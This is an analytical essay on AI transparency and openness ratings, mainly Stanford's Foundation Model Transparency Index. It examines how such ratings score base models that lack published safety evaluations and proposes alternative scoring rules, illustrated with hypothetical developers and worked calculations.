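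The 2025 edition addresses part of this. IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, both said they lack information from the firms that deploy their models, yet IBM scored 80% and Writer 100% on the usage data indicators. But the critics' objection to the choice of model still applies. They considered BLOOM the real flagship because the project had built it to demonstrate open development, but the index assessed the tuned version instead.

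They also objected to counting risk documents as transparency, comparing this to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison is fair for a list of hypothetical harms, which any developer can write quickly, but not for test results, which are closer to publishing how often the gun misfires. The index gives one point for the list and another for the results. In 2025, nine of the 13 companies had listed the risks they considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

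### StarCoder in 2024

StarCoder, a code-writing model from the open BigCode project, had the highest score in 2024, at 85. It is much closer to a base model than BLOOMZ is, because its developers trained it on source code and didn't teach it to follow instructions or refuse requests. A model with no alignment training can therefore lead the index, which is some reassurance for Ai2.

StarCoder's total score of 85 doesn't show how it did on safety. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used 100 indicators, of which seven concerned risks and five concerned mitigations. A model could score 85 whether it missed all 12 of these or earned them all, so anyone who cares about StarCoder's safety needs its results on the individual indicators.

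### The open developers of 2025

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, five of which have open-weight flagship models. On average, those five outscored the eight closed developers in every part of the index, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more popular, averaged 30. The table adds two closed developers for comparison. "Data properties" covers the size and make-up of the training data and outsiders' access to it.

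| Developer | Flagship | Weights | Total | Data properties (of 5) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
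| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Writer's total is double OpenAI's, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points on risks and mitigations and Writer earned four. DeepSeek's total is almost the same as OpenAI's, but it earned two of those ten points. The safety indicators are such a small part of the index that a company can score well by disclosing its costs, suppliers and organisation chart.

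A low score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Alibaba earned none of the ten points for Qwen 3, yet a later model from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B, resisted nearly all of HarmBench's attacks in the Apertus team's tests. Alibaba may have done a good deal of safety work that it didn't write about.

### Ratings of openness

The index gives little credit for publishing training data, which is what Ai2 does best. To earn the point for outside access to its training data, a developer only has to name one independent organisation that has access. IBM doesn't publish its training data, but it earned the point by naming Schellman, a firm that audits it. Ai2, which lets anyone download its training data, would earn the same point. IBM also earned the point for making its data replicable, because developers have to list the public and third-party datasets they used but don't have to provide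 anything for those they created internally.

Stanford CRFM borrowed that last indicator from the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. The definition is pass-or-fail. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. The developer doesn't have to publish data it has no right to share. When the Initiative tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and Pythia passed.

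A model can meet this definition without a safety evaluation, and a licence that restricts use for safety reasons can disqualify it. BLOOM falls short because its licence forbids certain harmful uses, so people aren't free to use the model for any purpose. The critics of the 2023 index thought the same restrictions should have earned BLOOMZ points for transparency.

The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires a developer to release the final weights and architecture, a technical report, a model card, a data card and evaluation results. The middle class, Open Tooling, adds the code for training and evaluation. The top class, Open Science, adds the training data and a research paper. Olmo 3 Base should qualify for the top class, given what Ai2 has published.

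This is the only one of the three openness ratings that requires evaluation results, and it requires them even in the lowest class. The results can be on any subject, so Ai2 can meet the requirement with the maths, code and general knowledge scores it already reports for Olmo 3 Base. A developer that has run WMDP could end up in the same class as one that hasn't.

The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, marks each release as open, partly open or closed on 14 criteria. The criteria cover the availability of weights, data and code, the quality of documentation, and the terms of access. Ai2's models have ranked at or near the top. The index marks the base model separately from the version most people use, so it can show, for instance, that a company has disclosed its fine-tuning data but not its pretraining data. None of the other ratings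 discussed here treats base models more carefully. Safety evaluation isn't one of the 14 criteria, and a developer can get full marks for a model card that contains no test results.

### What a high score means for someone choosing a model

A high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index means that a developer has disclosed a lot, but it may not have tested anything. A developer that listed its risks and mitigations but never ran a safety evaluation would lose four risk points and two mitigation points. It could still score 94, one point below IBM's record.

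Even IBM's full marks on risks would be of limited use to this company. The results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They come from ATTAQ, a set of adversarial questions, and range from 0.81 to 0.87 across seven categories such as violence, deception and discrimination, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Because they measure how the model tends to respond after alignment training, they are poor evidence about a Granite base model. To find this out, the company would have to read the report itself, not just the total score and the score for the risk indicators.

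A high openness rating is more useful to a buyer that can do its own testing. With the weights, data and checkpoints, such a buyer can measure toxicity on its own prompts or search the training data for problems, as Goodfire did with Olmo's preference data. A buyer without those skills has to rely on others to do this work. The Apertus team has done some of it for Olmo 3 Base, but nobody is known to have done it for Comma, and openness ratings don't show this difference.

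## How a rating should score a missing safety evaluation

If raters gave Olmo 3 Base a zero for risk evaluation, readers would learn only that Ai2 had published no results. A developer can get a zero like that in four different situations.

The developer may have run no test, in which case it doesn't know how much hazardous knowledge its model has.

A developer that publishes no safety evaluation may have run one and kept the results private. Bowen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. Meta said it had tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but published only a vague sentence saying it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users.

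The test may not apply. Nobody can measure how well refusal training works on a model that never had any.

A developer may openly say that it ran no safety evaluation. Saying so doesn't make the model any safer, but a company that wants to use the model then knows it must do its own testing.

Readers usually can't tell from silence which of these happened. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model, but it may have run one without reporting it. A stock reply is hardly more informative. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators in 2025 with the same sentence, which called the information proprietary, and that Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33. If a developer answered a question about weapons testing that way, readers still wouldn't know whether a test existed.

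Raters can help by printing a reason beside each score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) did some of this with published reports showing where a developer disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point. But most people compare totals, so raters still have to decide how a missing evaluation affects them.

### Three scoring rules

Raters could give zero for anything missing, exempt a developer from some indicators and calculate its percentage from the rest, or award the point for a clear statement that there is nothing to report. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these rules for AI ratings, so the case for each rests mostly on argument, with a little evidence from existing indices.

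The best argument for giving zeros is that developers know what they tested and can easily say so. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2023 index, similarly said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that if a rigorous search finds nothing on an indicator, the company hasn't been transparent about it. Zeros also leave little to argue about, since raters don't have to decide which indicators are relevant to which models.

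The main objection is that a zero for something the developer couldn't have done reflects the type of model rather than the developer's openness. This was part of the complaint about BLOOMZ. Researchers can also miss information when they search. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for information on the six companies that hadn't written their own reports. The agent found information the human researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

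Exempting a base model from indicators that don't apply to it avoids penalising it for lacking a chatbot's features. If five indicators can't apply to Olmo 3 Base, a percentage of the other 95 measures Ai2's disclosure more fairly. However, an exemption also raises the score of any developer that would have done badly on the removed indicators, so developers have a reason to claim that those indicators don't apply.

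Under the third rule, a developer gets credit for stating that it ran no safety tests. A transparency index measures disclosure, and this is a useful disclosure. Stanford HAI explains that a company earns the point even for disclosing that it doesn't pay its workers a living wage, because the index doesn't rate responsible conduct.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper on the index's 2023 edition, applies this rule to at least 14 of its 100 indicators. A developer earns the point by saying that it lacks the thing in question, such as a way for users to seek redress for harm. Two of the 14 concern mitigations, and a developer could earn both points by reporting that it didn't mitigate the model's risks. It could earn another by stating that it offered the model "as is", without guidance on responsible use.

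The rule may also encourage developers to disclose more. Companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, and Wan and colleagues report that much of the new information was about the human labour used to make training data, with several companies clarifying that they used none.

A statement takes almost no effort, so if it earned as much as an evaluation, a developer would have no reason to test. The 2023 edition avoided this by not accepting a statement in place of a risk evaluation. A developer had to publish actual measurements by the time it released the model, which seems right.

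### Two hypothetical developers

Suppose a rating has 100 indicators, including five on risks and five on mitigations, as the 2025 index does. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each release one base model with no mitigations, and each earns 70 of the 90 points outside those ten indicators. Alder runs no safety evaluation, while Birch runs one and earns three of the five risk points.

| Scoring rule | Alder | Birch |
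|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything missing | 70/100 = 70% | 73/100 = 73% |
| Both exempt from the mitigation indicators | 70/95 = 73.7% | 73/95 = 76.8% |
| Alder exempt from all ten, Birch only from mitigations | 70/90 = 77.8% | 73/95 = 76.8% |
| A point for each statement of absence | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

Exempting Alder from all ten indicators puts it ahead of Birch, which differs only in having tested its model and published the results. Birch earned 60% of the risk points but 77.8% of the points elsewhere, so including the risk indicators lowers its percentage. If Birch earned r risk points, it would beat Alder only if:

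(70 + r) / 95 > 70 / 90

This requires r to be more than 3.9, so Birch would need at least four of the five points. In 2025, IBM was the only company to earn more than three.

The rule is hardest on developers that disclose the most. If Alder and Birch had each earned only 30 of the other 90 points, two risk points would be enough for Birch to outscore Alder, but if they had each earned 85, Birch would need all five. A very open developer like Ai2 would therefore risk the largest drop in its score by testing its model.

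If a rating gives a point for every statement that an evaluation wasn't done, the result is a tie, provided Birch also says what it hasn't done. The evaluation then neither lowers nor raises Birch's ranking.

### A split rule

Alder couldn't have tested refusal training that its model didn't have, but it could have tested the model for hazardous knowledge. Raters should exempt developers only from what they could not have done, never from what they chose not to do. That suggests a split rule:

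1. The risk indicators apply to every released model.
2. The indicators on post-training mitigations apply only if the model has had post-training. The indicator on preventing theft of the weights applies only if the weights are not public.
3. Safety measures during pretraining count, and the indicators for them apply to every model, because any developer could have taken such measures.

This rule is a proposal, and none of the ratings described so far uses it. Bowen and colleagues argue for testing models both before and after mitigations, which gives some support for separating the first two parts, though their subject is companies' safety reports, not scoring base models. They found that most companies reported only one kind of test. For example, Anthropic reported tests of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, while Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its mitigations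 in place. A base model without mitigations can have only a pre-mitigation test, so if that is missing, the developer has reported nothing about the model's risks.

The rating needs the third part to be fair to a group that filtered its data. According to *fmti indicators*, a copy of the 2023 scoring notes hosted on Hugging Face, a developer earned the point for harmful-data filtering by describing its filter or by reporting that it had none. This is reasonable as a measure of disclosure, but a group with a filter as effective as the one O'Brien and colleagues built would have earned no more on that indicator than a group that reported having no filter.

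Applying the mitigation indicators only to developers that filter their data would repeat the mistake of full exemption. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, matches Birch except that it filters its data. Four mitigation indicators apply to Cedar, and it earns two of the four points. It scores 75/99, or 75.8%, about one percentage point below Birch, which did no filtering.

It would be better to add three indicators that apply to every model:

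- **Testing statement:** the developer says which kinds of safety test it ran, which results it is withholding, and which kinds it did not run.
- **Pretraining measures:** the developer describes what it did during pretraining to make the model safer, or says that it did nothing.
- **Evidence for those measures:** the developer publishes a test of whether they worked.

A downloadable base model would then have 98 applicable indicators: the original 90, the five on risks and these three.

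| Developer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, if it says nothing about testing or filtering | 70 | 71.4% |
| Alder, if it says that it did neither | 72 | 73.5% |
| Birch, which tested its model and says that it didn't filter | 75 | 76.5% |
| Cedar, which tested its model, filtered its data and tested the filter | 76 | 77.6% |

Alder gains two points for being candid but still scores below Birch, and filtering no longer puts Cedar at a disadvantage. Raters would have to avoid crediting Cedar twice for the same description, because three of the other 90 indicators already cover data processing. Cedar should get the last point even if the test shows that its filter failed, since users need to know that too.

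Changing the indicators would make scores harder to compare from year to year. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by living standards, changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, but is still among the most trusted indices of its kind. Most of the transparency index's indicators already changed in 2025, so it has less continuity to protect.

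### Withheld results

A developer may have good reason to withhold dangerous answers or the prompts that produced them, but it shouldn't earn the evaluation point just by saying it ran a test. In the 2023 edition, a developer earned nothing for a test by outsiders if the results stayed private, although raters could accept a reason for withholding part of an evaluation.

As a workable minimum, Bowen and colleagues suggest disclosing whether the model exceeded a danger threshold the developer set in advance, though they consider raw scores more transparent. By this standard, Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 would not earn the point, but the Apertus team's disclosure would, because it included WMDP scores even though the team withheld the criteria for its manual tests.

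### How developers could game the rules

Because base models are exempt from the mitigation indicators, a developer might prefer to have raters score its base model instead of its chat model. Suppose Birch also releases a chat model, which earns the same three risk points but only one of the five mitigation points. The chat model would score 74%, compared with 76.8% for the base model.

This concern is realistic because developers have a say in which model raters assess. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues let each company designate its own flagship, with guidance to consider cost, capabilities and effect on society. A company could reasonably argue for its base model on cost alone, since training the base model accounts for most of the cost of a model like Olmo 3 Think 32B. In 2025, companies chose their flagship in consultation with the raters, which makes it harder to put forward a base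 model. The split rule doesn't close the loophole, because it also exempts base models from the post-training indicators. To close it, raters would have to score both the base model and the post-trained model.

A developer could also release only a base model and leave the safety work to whoever turns it into a chatbot. That may be an honest research release, and raters shouldn't treat it as cheating. But the score should come with a note that the model has had no post-training and that some indicators therefore don't apply, so that readers don't mistake an exemption for a pass.

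A developer can also game a rating by running an easy test. The 2023 edition had separate indicators for unintentional harm, such as bias and toxicity, and intentional harm, such as cyberattacks and weapons. Each required tests of more than one risk. Wan and colleagues merged the two indicators in 2025, so a developer that had tested only for toxicity and truthfulness, as Ai2 did with the first OLMo, might now earn the single evaluation point. Raters could separate the indicators again and, for base models, ask for at least the small set of as-is tests that a modest laboratory can afford.

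A developer whose test produced an alarming result could also lie and say it had never run one. Raters can't prevent this, but the testing statement would at least require an explicit lie where silence would otherwise have been enough. Some developers will probably refuse to make the statement and accept the lost point. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies already disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because they fear lawsuits.

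### Separate scores for disclosure and safety

Under all of these rules, a developer could earn full marks on risks by publishing rigorous tests showing that its model knows more about pathogens than any other. That is how a transparency index is meant to work. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the index, told Stanford HAI that making the facts public lets regulators and lawmakers decide what has to change. But a company choosing a model could easily mistake a high transparency score for a sign of safety.

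Raters could reduce that confusion by reporting test results in a separate column and entering "unknown" when a test is missing. The scoring rules for missing disclosures would not work in that column, because a zero for safety would imply that the model is dangerous, and leaving the test out of an average would assume that the model does as well on it as on everything else.

Outsiders' results could fill some of these gaps, although they can't earn the developer points for disclosure. For Olmo 3 Base 32B, the disclosure column would show that Ai2 has published no safety evaluation, while the safety column would list the Apertus team's results. For Comma, which has no known results, the safety column would be marked "unknown". The 2023 edition awarded a point if outsiders could evaluate a model's limitations, even if nobody had. An open model could easily earn that point, but a buyer also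 needs to know whether anyone has evaluated the model.

The safety column should list results instead of combining them into one number, so that polite output can't offset a high score on weapons knowledge.

There is some evidence that publishing measured results can improve products. Bommasani and colleagues describe two audits of face recognition systems. The first found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in three companies' systems. The second, a year later, tested those three companies' systems and two others. The differences had shrunk considerably in the first three but were still large in the two new ones. This is a small comparison, and the companies may have had other reasons to improve.

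A list of results is less convenient than a single score, and journalists and developers may keep quoting the disclosure total alone. That seems a smaller problem than buyers treating the total as a measure of safety.

### A score for each model

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes a standard format in which each report covers one developer and one model or model family. A family is too broad a unit for safety results. Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think belong to the same family, but Ai2 has published safety results only for Think.

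Scoring one flagship per company has a similar weakness. Mistral's flagship was the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. The indicators had also changed, and Mistral didn't write its own report the second time, so the choice of model explains only part of the fall. A reader who looked up Mistral's 2025 score to learn about one of its open models would have found a score for Medium 3 instead.

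Scoring every model would take a lot of work. The 2025 edition took the team a year for 13 models. However, many answers are the same throughout a release, such as who supplied the processors. For a release of five models, raters could score 90 indicators once and the ten on risks and mitigations separately for each model, making 140 decisions instead of 500. The true number would be somewhat higher because capability tests also differ between models.

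Intermediate checkpoints from the same training stage could share one entry, unless the developer removed hazardous knowledge partway through that stage. Ai2's safety results for Olmo 3 Think 32B would then count only toward that model's score.
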